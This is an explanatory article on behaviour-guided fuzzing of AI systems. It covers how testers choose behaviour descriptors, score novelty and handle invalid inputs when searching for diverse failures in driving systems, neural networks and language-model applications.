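# Behaviour-guided fuzzing of AI systems: generating test cases by seeking diverse behaviour

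## What behaviour-guided fuzzing is

Behaviour-guided fuzzing is a way of testing systems that have learned what to do from data, such as the driving system of an autonomous car, a robot's control policy or an application built on a language model. A testing program runs the system on many altered inputs and records what the system does each time. If an input leads to behaviour the program has not recorded before, the program keeps that input and alters it further. The aim is to find many different failures, which is harder than finding many failures that may all be alike.

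A program that tests a driving system in a simulator might vary the traffic at one junction overnight and report a hundred crashes. Suppose that in every recording the car pulled out in front of a van coming from the left, with only small differences in the van's speed and the weather. The crashes probably share one fault, so ninety-nine of the recordings add almost nothing to the first. Ten crashes would be more useful if one came from overtaking, another from braking late behind a bus and another from drifting across a lane line, because each could point to something separate to repair. The repeats also take up machine time. A simulator needs from seconds to tens of seconds for each scenario, according to *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023), so every repeat displaces a run that might have shown something else.

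The junction is invented, but real tests also find the same failures repeatedly. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for likely ways a vehicle could fail, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that it tends to "repeatedly converge on single failures". Adding a reward for trajectories unlike the earlier ones gave a more diverse set. Testing without any search repeats itself too. Cheng and colleagues ran a random tester against Apollo, Baidu's driving system, at a junction without traffic lights. It drew a scenario at random from a starting set, changed it and ran it, with no feedback from earlier runs. Over five 12-hour sessions, it produced an average of 37.8 violations of the safety rules (collisions, crossed lines, destinations not reached) per session, which the researchers sorted by hand into an average of 6.2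 kinds.

### The vocabulary

The word "fuzz" goes back to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. That definition fits learned systems only loosely, because they can also fail on ordinary inputs. A driving system, for example, may respond badly to a van changing lanes. In work on learned systems, fuzzing usually means automatically running many generated or mutated inputs and checking for failures.

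The system under test is the model, policy or application in which the tester is looking for failures. A seed is an input that the fuzzer keeps so it can make new inputs from it, and the corpus is the set of seeds. Mutation means changing a seed to make a new input, for example by flipping a byte in a file, moving a van ten metres or swapping a word in a prompt. Each run produces a trace, which is the recorded sequence of states, actions or outputs. For a driving system, the trace might hold the position, heading, speed and acceleration of every vehicle at each moment.

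An oracle is the rule, program or judge that decides whether a run failed. Early fuzzers needed only a crude oracle that checked whether the program crashed. A driving system needs a rule applied to the trace of the run. For example, Cheng and colleagues compute the smallest distance between the car and any other vehicle during the run, and count a collision when that distance is zero.

Distinct failures are those that remain after the tester merges failures of the same kind. In ordinary software, repairs sometimes provide a ground truth for this merging, because crashes stopped by the same repair can be counted as one bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) ran 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes the names a C++ compiler produces, on 812 successive versions of the program to see which version stopped each crash. Nine repairs accounted for all but about a hundred inputs.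 Three of the nine bugs caused roughly 98 per cent of the crashes, while the rarest caused only two. One of the two fuzzers in the experiment produced significantly more crashes that its own bookkeeping counted as unique, but its lead in actual bugs fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

A learned system seldom comes with such a record, because there is often no single line of code to repair. Researchers group failures by similarity instead. *scenoRITA* (2021) clusters collisions by eight features measured at the first moment of impact. For *Dance of the ADS* (2024), researchers clustered trajectories and sorted the clusters by hand into 54 types of collision scenario, a number that would presumably have been different under another grouping rule. They caution that one type can recur in different places, in different weather and with different objects.

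The oracle's labels can't be used to count distinct failures. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,000 runs of the Autoware driving system under the fuzzer of *DriveFuzz* (2022). At least one oracle reported a failure in 169 of them, and those runs carried 150 labels for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for collisions and 10 for getting stuck. Neither the number of label types (four) nor the number of failing runs (169) is the number of distinct failures. A label records a symptom, and two collisions can come from quite different interactions between the car and the traffic.

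### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Conventional fuzzers already use feedback. AFL and libFuzzer, two of the most popular, measure code coverage, meaning the parts of a program that have run so far. As *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes, the fuzzer keeps a mutated input if it made the program run code that no earlier input had reached, such as the other branch of an if-statement. Suppose a program checks the first byte of a file, then the second, and has a bug behind both checks. An input that passes only the first check causes no crash, but the fuzzer saves it because it reached new code. Later mutations can then keep the first byte and change the second, so the fuzzer doesn't have to get both right at once by chance.

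This works because a conventional program runs different code when it behaves differently, but a neural network runs mostly the same code for every input. Its computation is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The underlying software contains branches, but Odena and Goodfellow point out that many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's architecture fixes in advance. The network therefore runs nearly the same instructions in the same order for a picture of an empty road as for a picture of a child on the road. Its output for each picture depends on the learned weights, which are stored as data and so are missed by any measure of executed code.

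Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks trained to recognise digits or photographs, steer a car or detect malware. The inputs reached 100 per cent line coverage of the Python code for all 15 networks, but strongly activated at most about a third of the neurons in any of them. For most of the systems, a single input was enough to reach full code coverage, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage would keep its first input and discard the rest. They also found a steering network that correctly turned left on one image of a road but turned right into the guard rail on a slightly darker copy, which is the kind of difference a tester wants the feedback to detect.

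Code coverage can still help test the hand-written parts of a large system, which do contain faults. Apollo, for example, is a chain of modules for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control, and only some of these consist mainly of neural networks. When Apollo drove into a traffic cone in one of the simulations of *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021), the researchers traced the crash through the source code to what they believed was a logical flaw in planning. But coverage of the planning code does not show whether a test has given the perception network a kind of scene it mishandles.

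### The general loop

Behaviour-guided fuzzing keeps the machinery of the conventional fuzzer and replaces the feedback. Where AFL checks for new code, the behaviour-guided fuzzer checks whether the system has done something new. The tester supplies a few starting seeds, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a seed from the corpus.
2. Mutate it to make a new input.
3. Run the system under test on that input.
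4. Record the trace.
5. Apply the oracle, and store the input as a failure if the run failed.
6. Score diversity: reduce the trace to a behaviour descriptor, a set of numbers or labels that summarises it, and compute how far this descriptor lies from those of earlier runs in the archive.
7. Keep the input as a new seed if it meets the keeping rule, and otherwise discard it.
8. Go back to step 1, unless the budget has run out.

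At the junction, one mutation might start the van ten metres closer. The car edges out, brakes and stops halfway across, and nothing hits it. The oracle passes the run, so a fuzzer that saved only crashes would discard the scenario. A behaviour-guided fuzzer keeps it if no earlier run left the car standing in the middle of the junction, and the next mutation can add a motorcycle to this already awkward situation. The method rests on the empirical assumption that unusual behaviour lies closer to undiscovered failures than usual behaviour does. This can be wrong, because a system may have many harmless ways of parking. A fuzzer that skips the diversity score and picks its seeds and mutations blindly is doing a form of random testing.

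Four parts of the loop are for the tester to choose: the descriptor, the diversity score, the keeping rule and the stopping budget.

The descriptor probably matters most, because it determines which runs can count as different. If it records only the car's speed and heading, two runs that differ only in the colour of the van count as the same behaviour, which is usually what the tester wants. If the colour sometimes causes perception errors, the descriptor will reflect them only when they change how the car moves. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing methods rely on isolated measures of diversity and neglect how the factors in a scenario affect each other. The diversity score then measures the distance between two descriptors, and so how far a new run is from those in the archive.

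The keeping rule determines how new a test's behaviour must be for the test to join the corpus, and whether a test can join for any other reason. Many fuzzers also compute a failure score, which measures how close a run came to failing. *DriveFuzz* uses measures of driving quality to seek bad driving, whether or not that driving is new. It found 30 new bugs in two driving systems, which shows that guidance other than variety can work. Cheng and colleagues keep a passing scenario if it either shows new behaviour or comes closer to a violation than the seed it came from.

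The tester can set the budget in hours or in runs. This choice can affect which method does better, since computing a diversity score takes time that a random tester would spend on more runs. One long session may also be a poor use of the budget. In the cxxfilt experiment in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, every 24-hour session found the three common bugs, but none found all nine.

### Where the idea came from

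The idea of spreading tests out is older than behaviour-guided fuzzing. Chen and colleagues developed adaptive random testing in the 2000s, and one of their papers is subtitled "The ART of test case diversity". The classic, best-known form generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the tests already run. The reasoning is that failing inputs tend to cluster, so an input close to a passing test will probably pass too. The benefit was disputed early on. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) lists a 2006 paper entitled "Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing?". The classic form measures distance between inputs and does not use information about what the program does with them.

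Novelty search measures distance between behaviours. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in evolutionary computation in 2008, and robots in mazes were among its first applications. In a deceptive maze, the path that seems to lead towards the exit ends at a wall, so a search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck there. Lehman and Stanley removed the goal and rewarded each controller for behaving unlike the others. In their later work, this found good solutions to two deceptive robot tasks faster and more consistently than rewarding progress did, according to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013). The behaviour descriptor and the archive both belong to this tradition. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) sets out the standard version, in which the archive records what the search has already explored and steers it towards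 new behaviour.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that seeking new behaviour often differs from trying everything, because many different controllers produce the same behaviour, so the space of behaviours is far smaller than the space of controllers. The same is true of test inputs. For example, a thousand positions of the van may all end in the same smooth stop. The paper also warns that novelty search gets lost when the domain has no restrictions.

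The loop came from coverage-guided fuzzing, and researchers added the other parts over several years. In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow applied the loop to neural networks, keeping inputs whose internal activations were far from those of earlier inputs. Adaptive stress testing gained its reward for dissimilar trajectories in 2019. The 2021 paper on the scene fuzzer that found the traffic-cone crash compared methods by the trajectories they covered. Its headline result, three risky cases in 40 iterations against none for a random fuzzer, is too small to be strong evidence. The approach took its present form in 2022 and 2023 with MDPFuzz, which tests trained control policies, and BehAVExplor, which tests driving systems. Both use novelty of behaviour and closeness to failure to guide the choice of tests.

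Cheng and colleagues describe BehAVExplor as "behavior-guided fuzzing", but use "behavior diversity guided testing" in their title. Similar ideas are called diversity-guided testing, and the reference list of *STADA* (2026) includes a 2025 paper on "diversity-oriented driving scenario exploration". A reader searching the literature will need several of these terms and should expect some false matches. For example, Nguyen and Grunske (2022) also use the term "behavioral diversity" in *BeDivFuzz*, but they test ordinary programs such as Ant and Tomcat, and by diversity they mean that the inputs exercise many branches of the code, each about equally often.

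## Choosing which behaviour to record

Before a fuzzer can look for diverse tests, the tester has to decide what should vary. Researchers use "diversity" to mean variety in the inputs, in a network's internal activations or in what the system does. Tests that are diverse in one of these senses are often not diverse in another, so a fuzzer that collects very different inputs may collect few different behaviours.

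### Inputs, activations and behaviour

Three invented runs at the junction show the disagreement. In each of them the car wants to turn across the traffic.

| Run | Scene | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Van 31 metres away, dry, noon | Waits, then turns behind the van |
| B | Van 32 metres away, dry, noon | Turns in front of the van, which brakes hard |
| C | Cyclist, heavy rain, night | Waits, then turns behind the cyclist |

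Scenes A and B differ by one metre, so they are near duplicates when measured by the distance between inputs. Scenes A and C differ in almost every pixel of the camera image, but the car does the same thing in both. After run A, a fuzzer that rewards unusual inputs would keep C and discard B, although B is the near miss. A fuzzer that recorded how the vehicles moved would keep B and discard C. Recording activations would probably give the same result as comparing inputs, because a perception network responds differently to rain, darkness and a bicycle even if the car still waits.

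Text works the same way. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" didn't change the model's correct answer of "not equivalent", but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it to "equivalent".

You can't always tell from a paper's vocabulary which kind of variety the researchers measured. Pei and colleagues guided their tests by internal activations, but reported the diversity of the resulting images as the average L1 distance from the original image (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels). Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, make "failure diversity" an explicit goal of the search, but their distance compares only the texts sent to the application, not its answers.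 Input distance has the advantage that a tester can compute it before running anything, but it doesn't distinguish run A from run B.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

The first substitute for code coverage came from inside the network. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017: the share of a network's units ("neurons") that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests $T$, a threshold $t$ and a set of neurons $N$,

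$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $out(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate this with a network of six neurons. One input pushes four of them above zero, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one neuron exceeds 0.75, so at that threshold the same test on the same network scores 0.17.

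Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, leaves a fuzzer room to improve. All 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, together reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent coverage on Pei and colleagues' three digit-recognition networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes the hope behind the approach, which is that states ordinary inputs seldom activate are more likely to be associated with errors. Odena and Goodfellow describe two refinements that quickly followed. K-multisection coverage divides the range of values each neuron took during training into k parts and counts the parts that the tests reach. Boundary coverage checks whether tests push a neuron beyond set bounds. Odena and Goodfellow's own fuzzer, TensorFuzz, uses distances between activations instead.

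Doubts about coverage appeared within two years, including in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whose title states its conclusion. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage testing had probably found faults because it searched for adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to make a network err), and that coverage itself contributed little.

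Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran the largest of these early tests. They took sets of 100 images, equally divided among the classes, and altered them with two standard adversarial attacks. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewards evenly spread activations, and they varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks that recognise digits, recognise objects or steer a car. They correlated coverage with the share of attacks that succeeded, how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, with 64 correlations for each measure. For attack success, two correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or more) and 33 were negative. For naturalness, one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. For evenness, three were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

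In one of their smaller experiments, they took 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them until coverage had risen by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the images as 8s. Images of eights already activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the easiest way for the search to raise coverage was to make the images look more like an 8.

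A weakness of the design is that the term that raises coverage interferes with the attack, since both affect how the image is changed. The average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its highest weight, and this interference may explain some of the negative correlations. The researchers also examined images from DeepXplore's own generator, which doesn't use their term, and again found no correlation strong enough to support neuron coverage. They claim only a lack of correlation, not that the measure is useless.

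Their argument from first principles seems to me harder to escape than any single correlation, and it doesn't depend on the attacks at all.

Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A picture of a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, so coverage is complete, although no test has shown the network a stop sign on its own. A network of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but the pattern in which every neuron is active is enough for full coverage.

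Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, asked whether a tester would do better to ignore the network's internals and measure the variety of the images. They passed each image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and used the activations of a late layer as a feature vector. Their most successful measure, geometric diversity, is the determinant $\det(VV^T)$, where each row of $V$ is the feature vector of one image. The determinant equals the squared volume of the box that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length one and lie at an angle $\theta$, it is $1-\cos^2\theta$, or $\sin^2\theta$, which is zero if the vectors are identical and one if they are at right angles.

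The researchers also grouped misclassified images by features and kind of mistake, and counted each cluster as one fault. Across four datasets and five networks, geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults a test set revealed. Coverage correlated with neither faults nor image diversity. However, the clusters depend partly on image features, which may favour a measure built from image features. The study used natural images and did not examine whether either measure can guide test generation.

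Ren and colleagues studied that question in language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. In their classification experiment, they started from 1,000 texts and used each fuzzing method to generate 10,000 mutated ones. Random mutation produced 1,589 texts that the model misclassified. Guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Boundary coverage produced 1,815, and a combination of three criteria produced 2,045, about 29 per cent more than random mutation. Some of these texts may fail for the same reason. Ren and colleagues also report no running time for the random method, so the gain for equal computing time is unknown. Internal activations can evidently help guide fuzzing, but neuron coverage, the original measure, added almost nothing in this experiment.

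### Features a person can read

A tester can instead choose a few properties that matter and spread the tests over them. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) does this with a map. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, one axis can be boldness and the other discontinuity (breaks in the stroke). Each cell holds the image that came closest to making the network fail, among those tried with that combination of features.

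The search picks a filled cell at random, mutates its image and runs the network on the result. It finds the new image's cell by multiplying each feature value by a constant and rounding down. With a constant of 100, for example, a boldness of 0.372 falls in column 37. The search stores the new image if the cell is empty, or replaces the existing image if the new one is closer to causing a failure. The failure score is the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, so a negative score means a misclassification. For the second task, steering a simulated car, the score is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

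To choose the axes, Zohdinasab and colleagues asked human assessors to look at existing inputs together with the system's response, name the features that seemed to matter and rate each input, usually on a five-level scale. The researchers then looked for a formula to measure each feature and correlated its values with the ratings. For digits, the correlation was 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for rotation, but only 0.05 for smoothness. For roads, the correlations for smoothness, complexity and orientation were between 0.58 and 0.66. The values on an axis may therefore not match what people understand by its name, even when the name is readable.

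In both tasks, DeepHyperion found failures in many regions of the map, while the existing generators used for comparison left parts of it unexplored and found failures only in a narrow region. The comparison somewhat favours DeepHyperion, because its search is designed to fill the same map that the researchers used to judge the tools. The practical benefit is less open to doubt, because a developer who sees a patch of failures among thin, broken digits knows what kind of training data to look at.

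Boldness and the number of turns in a road are properties of the input. With these axes alone, the system's behaviour affects the search only through the failure score. The method also allows behavioural axes, such as how far the car swings from side to side, which the tester would compute from the trace.

### Learned descriptors

Choosing features takes time, and traces can differ in ways that nobody thought to name. The alternative is to derive the descriptor from recorded data.

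Clustering sorts similar runs into groups, and each run's descriptor is its group number. Some studies of driving systems group traces this way. The tester still has to choose how to measure similarity and how fine the groups should be. A late emergency stop may be grouped with ordinary stops if there are very few groups, and the same stop in sun and in rain may count as two behaviours if there are very many.

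An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an item, so that items the network treats as similar get similar lists. The VGG-16 features are embeddings of images, and other researchers use embeddings of texts or robot policies. Which items count as similar depends on what the network was trained to do. VGG-16 was trained to sort photographs into categories, so it is probably better at telling a van from a bus than at telling a safe gap from a dangerous one.

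An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The first compresses a trace into a short list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the trace from that list. A recording of speed, heading and two coordinates at 200 moments contains 800 numbers, which the first network might compress to eight. If the second can rebuild the recording well, the eight numbers hold most of what varied. But training usually minimises the average error over all traces. A half-second jerk of the steering wheel in one run out of a thousand hardly affects that average, so the autoencoder may drop it, even though a tester would want to notice it.

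An archive is harder to use when nobody can say what its axes mean. If the cell for bold, broken digits is empty, the tester knows to try making one, but if a region is empty on a plot of an autoencoder's third and seventh numbers, the tester can't tell whether it represents an untested behaviour or a movement that no car could make. An axis may also follow the weather or the camera noise without anyone noticing. A developer can't do much with the finding that failures are concentrated where the fifth number is high. Retraining the autoencoder changes what the numbers mean, so the tester must then recompute every descriptor in the archive. Testers can try to interpret an axis by watching a few runs from each end and correlating it with known quantities such as speed, but some axes will probably remain obscure.

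### Checking a descriptor before relying on it

A good descriptor is repeatable, separates failures with different causes, ignores irrelevant variation and takes little compute. A tester can check all four properties on a few dozen runs before a long campaign.

To check repeatability, the tester might run 20 seeds ten times each. Descriptors from the same seed should lie much closer together than descriptors from different seeds. Simulators and language models often respond a little differently to the same input, and a descriptor that magnifies those differences makes old tests look new. The corpus then keeps growing even when the fuzzer repeats old tests, and replaying a saved test doesn't reproduce the behaviour it was saved for.

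A measure can also depend on which tests came earlier and in what order. Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion, scores how the activations within each layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower its score and that the order of the tests can change it. Ren and colleagues also found that order mattered in an incremental version of the measure. In one comparison on Llama 2, that version scored 0.557 for 2,500 texts of one class and 0.551 for 5,000 texts of the same class. A fuzzer using such a score might keep a test in one session and discard it in the next because the other tests arrived in a different order.

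To check that the descriptors separate different causes, the tester needs some known failures, such as a late brake and a drift across a lane line, and checks that their descriptors are far apart. If they coincide, the fuzzer will discard the first drift as a repeat of the late brake. A sign of this problem is that the corpus stops growing early while random testing still finds new kinds of failure. In an extreme case, Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage in BERT with a threshold of 0.25. Their initial 5,000 ordinary texts already gave a coverage of 1.000, so practically no later text could count as new.

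The reverse check is to change something that should not matter, such as the colour of the van, and see whether the descriptor stays the same. Ren and colleagues did something similar on a large scale, adding either 5,000 harmlessly altered texts or 5,000 altered texts that the model misclassified to the same original set. In encoder-only models such as BERT, boundary coverage rose by 0.193 with the harmless texts and 0.198 with the misclassified ones. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, the harmless texts raised it more, by 0.208 against 0.199. A fuzzer guided by this measure would collect spelling variants almost as readily as failures, so its count of "new" behaviours would keep rising even when it found no more distinct failures.

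A finer descriptor tends to separate more causes, but also to pick up more of the variation it should ignore. DeepHyperion lets the user redraw the finished map with larger or smaller cells, which helps with reading the results but can't recover a test that the search discarded.

How much the time spent recording behaviour matters depends on how long a run takes. Summarising a trace adds little time to a driving simulation that lasts tens of seconds, but it may take longer than a small image classifier needs to answer. In the classification experiment by Ren and colleagues, guidance by neuron coverage took about 97 seconds and the three criteria together about 265. For translation and summarisation, the figures were about 2,146 and 7,702 seconds. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl add that measures tied to a network's structure can be burdensome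 because developers retrain models so often. A descriptor takes too long to compute if guided fuzzing beats random testing over an equal number of runs but loses over an equal number of hours.

### Noise and invalid inputs

A search for new behaviour also rewards broken tests. Suppose a mutation places the van inside the car at the start of a simulation, and the physics engine throws both vehicles into the air. No earlier trace looks like this, so the run gets a very high diversity score, and the fuzzer keeps the scenario and mutates it further. Meaningless inputs can score highly too. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar generator for driving networks, and found many road scenes that had turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angle.

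Conventional fuzzing has a similar problem. Nguyen and Grunske point out that malformed inputs often exercise only a program's error handling, so their fuzzer uses feedback about whether an input was valid as well as which code it reached.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five test generators on three classification tasks and checked the validity of the inputs with two automated validators and 220 human assessors. The automated validators accepted 84 per cent of the inputs, but some valid inputs no longer matched their expected labels. If a generator alters a 3 until people read it as an 8, and the network classifies it as an 8, the oracle reports a failure although the network is right. The share of usable tests is therefore lower than 84 per cent, and a fuzzer that selects for strangeness could plausibly do worse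 than these generators did.

Limiting what a mutation can do prevents some broken tests. Zohdinasab and colleagues mutate the curves that make up a digit rather than its individual pixels, so that a small change still looks like handwriting. The roads they generate must not cross themselves, and the program repeats a mutation until the result passes the checks. Sorokin and colleagues use rules that remove impossible combinations, such as a choice of cuisine in a request for a car repair shop. Such rules catch only the faults that somebody foresaw. Replaying a test before it enters the archive catches some of the noise. A person can also review the entries with the highest diversity scores, where broken tests are likely to be concentrated.

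## Scoring how new a behaviour is

Several formulas can produce the diversity score, and they sometimes disagree about which of two runs is newer.

Suppose a tester at the junction records two numbers for each run, the share of the time the car stood still and its smallest gap to another vehicle in tens of metres. The archive holds three runs, at (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.7). In the first, the car stood still for a fifth of the time and came within one metre of another vehicle. A new run x, at (0.25, 0.15), is close to the first two archived runs. In another new run y, at (0.6, 0.2), the car stood still for more than half the time and came within two metres of another vehicle, a combination unlike any in the archive. A useful score should rate y as newer than x.

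### Distance to earlier runs

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest archived run,

$$N(b) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert b - a \rVert$$

where $b$ is the descriptor of the new run, $A$ is the archive and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. For x this gives $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}$, or about 0.07. The archived run nearest to y is the one at (0.3, 0.1), at a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.32. The reasoning is that if even the closest earlier run is far away, the fuzzer has seen nothing like the new one. Odena and Goodfellow use this score for activations in TensorFuzz.

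The weakness of this score is that it depends on a single archived run. If a simulator glitch has left one bad recording at (0.6, 0.21), the score of y drops from 0.32 to 0.01, and the fuzzer stops exploring a region it has never properly tested.

Novelty search uses an average instead. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, want the score to measure how sparsely earlier behaviours fill the surrounding region, so they take the mean distance to the $k$ nearest ones:

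$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(b,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $b$, drawn from the archive and the population of controllers the search is currently evolving. A fuzzer without a population uses the archive alone. The tester chooses a distance that suits the descriptor, such as one between whole driving traces. With $k = 2$, x scores 0.07 and y scores 0.36. The bad recording would reduce y's score only to 0.16. With $k = 3$, the scores are 0.31 and 0.42, because the remote run at (0.8, 0.7) now counts towards both. The ratio of y's score to x's falls from about five to less than one and a half.

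Averaging can also give repeated behaviours high scores. Suppose the next run lands on (0.8, 0.7), which is already in the archive. Its nearest neighbour is at distance 0, but its second nearest is 0.78 away, so with $k = 2$ it scores 0.39, which is higher than y's score. An isolated behaviour can keep scoring as new until the archive holds $k$ copies of it. A tester can prevent this by also requiring a minimum distance to the nearest neighbour.

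Most studies of novelty search have used Lehman and Stanley's value of $k = 15$. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tried six values from 1 to 199 on simulated robots in six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each setting. When the archive collected the most novel behaviours, the robots solved the mazes most often with $k$ between 15 and 100. Without an archive, values between 5 and 15 did best. No value did significantly better than 15 in any arrangement. The descriptor in these experiments was only the robot's final position, so a fuzzer with a longer descriptor may need a different value.

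Both distance scores work poorly when an axis has no limit. Lehman and Stanley's search solved a walled maze in 39 of 40 runs. When they removed two outer walls, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100, because a robot could always score well by wandering a little farther into the empty space outside. Rewarding progress towards the exit did no better, with 2 of 100. A fuzzer could likewise use up its test runs on cars that leave the road and drive across an empty field. The tester can cap each axis at the point where differences stop mattering, for example by recording every gap above 20 metres as 20.

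### Probability density and grid cells

A density score treats a run as new if it would be improbable given the earlier ones. One common estimate places a bell-shaped hill on each earlier run and averages their heights at the new descriptor:

$$\hat{p}(b) \propto \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b-a\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The width $h$ determines how far each hill spreads. With $h = 0.2$, the average is 0.63 at x and 0.14 at y. A lower density means a newer behaviour, so y is again newer. Density has the advantage of reflecting how often something happens, so one earlier near miss does not make near misses ordinary. But this works only if the tester fits the estimate to all the runs, because an archive that rejected repeats does not record how often each behaviour occurred.

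The result depends heavily on the width. With $h = 1$, both runs score 0.91. With $h = 0.01$, both densities are practically zero and almost any run looks new. A model with too simple a shape causes a different error. A single circular bell curve fitted to the three archived runs would peak at about (0.43, 0.30), where no run has been, and would make y look more familiar than x. MDPFuzz, the fuzzer for trained control policies, guides its search with a more flexible density model.

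A grid like DeepHyperion's avoids these calculations. With intervals of width $w$ on each axis, rounding down gives a run's cell:

$$c(b) = \left(\left\lfloor b_1/w \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor b_2/w \right\rfloor\right)$$

A run counts as new if its cell is empty. With cells 0.5 wide, x falls in cell (0, 0), which already holds two runs, and y falls in cell (1, 0), which is empty, so only y is new. The check takes one lookup regardless of the archive's size.

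The usual errors occur at the borders between cells. Standstill shares of 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different cells even though the runs are nearly identical, while shares of 0.01 and 0.49 fall in the same cell. If repeated runs of one test vary slightly, a test close to a border may look new on one run and old on the next.

A search can still succeed with coarse cells. Lehman and Stanley rounded the robot's final position to the centre of a grid square and tried 24 grids, the coarsest having only four squares. All but four of the 960 runs solved the maze within 500,000 trials. Runs with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, took about three times as many trials as runs with exact positions. But their search still measured the distance between squares, so it counted a far square as newer than a neighbouring one. A simple check for empty cells ignores that distance. Merging behaviours that lie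 far apart was more harmful. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, opposite corners of the maze could look the same, and the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

Grids also have too many cells when there are many axes. Ten intervals on each of two axes make 100 cells, but on eight axes they make 100 million, and nearly every run would land in an empty one. One alternative is to fix the number of cells and assign each run to the nearest of a set of chosen centres. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, point out that each cell's volume then grows exponentially with the number of axes, so a small mutation seldom leads out of it. They replace cells with a smooth influence around each stored solution, which is stronger for better solutions and fades with distance. If all solutions are equally good, this ranks new runs in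 the same order as distance to the nearest stored solution. The method removes the borders between cells, but someone again has to choose a width, in this case how far each solution's influence extends.

### Putting the axes on a common scale

Every score so far depends on the units of measurement. If the tester records the gap in metres instead of tens of metres, the second number in each descriptor becomes ten times larger, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

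| Score | x, gap in tens of metres | y, gap in tens of metres | x, gap in metres | y, gap in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Mean distance, $k = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Density, $h = 0.2$ (low means new) | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Enters a new cell, $w = 0.5$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fuzzer that keeps every run with a nearest distance above 0.1 would reject x before the change of units and keep it afterwards. The change can also alter which of two runs scores as newer. A run at (0.25, 0.3) has a nearest distance of 0.21 in the original units, below that of y, but 2.00 after the change, about twice that of y. The gap now dominates the distance, so differences in waiting time hardly affect it.

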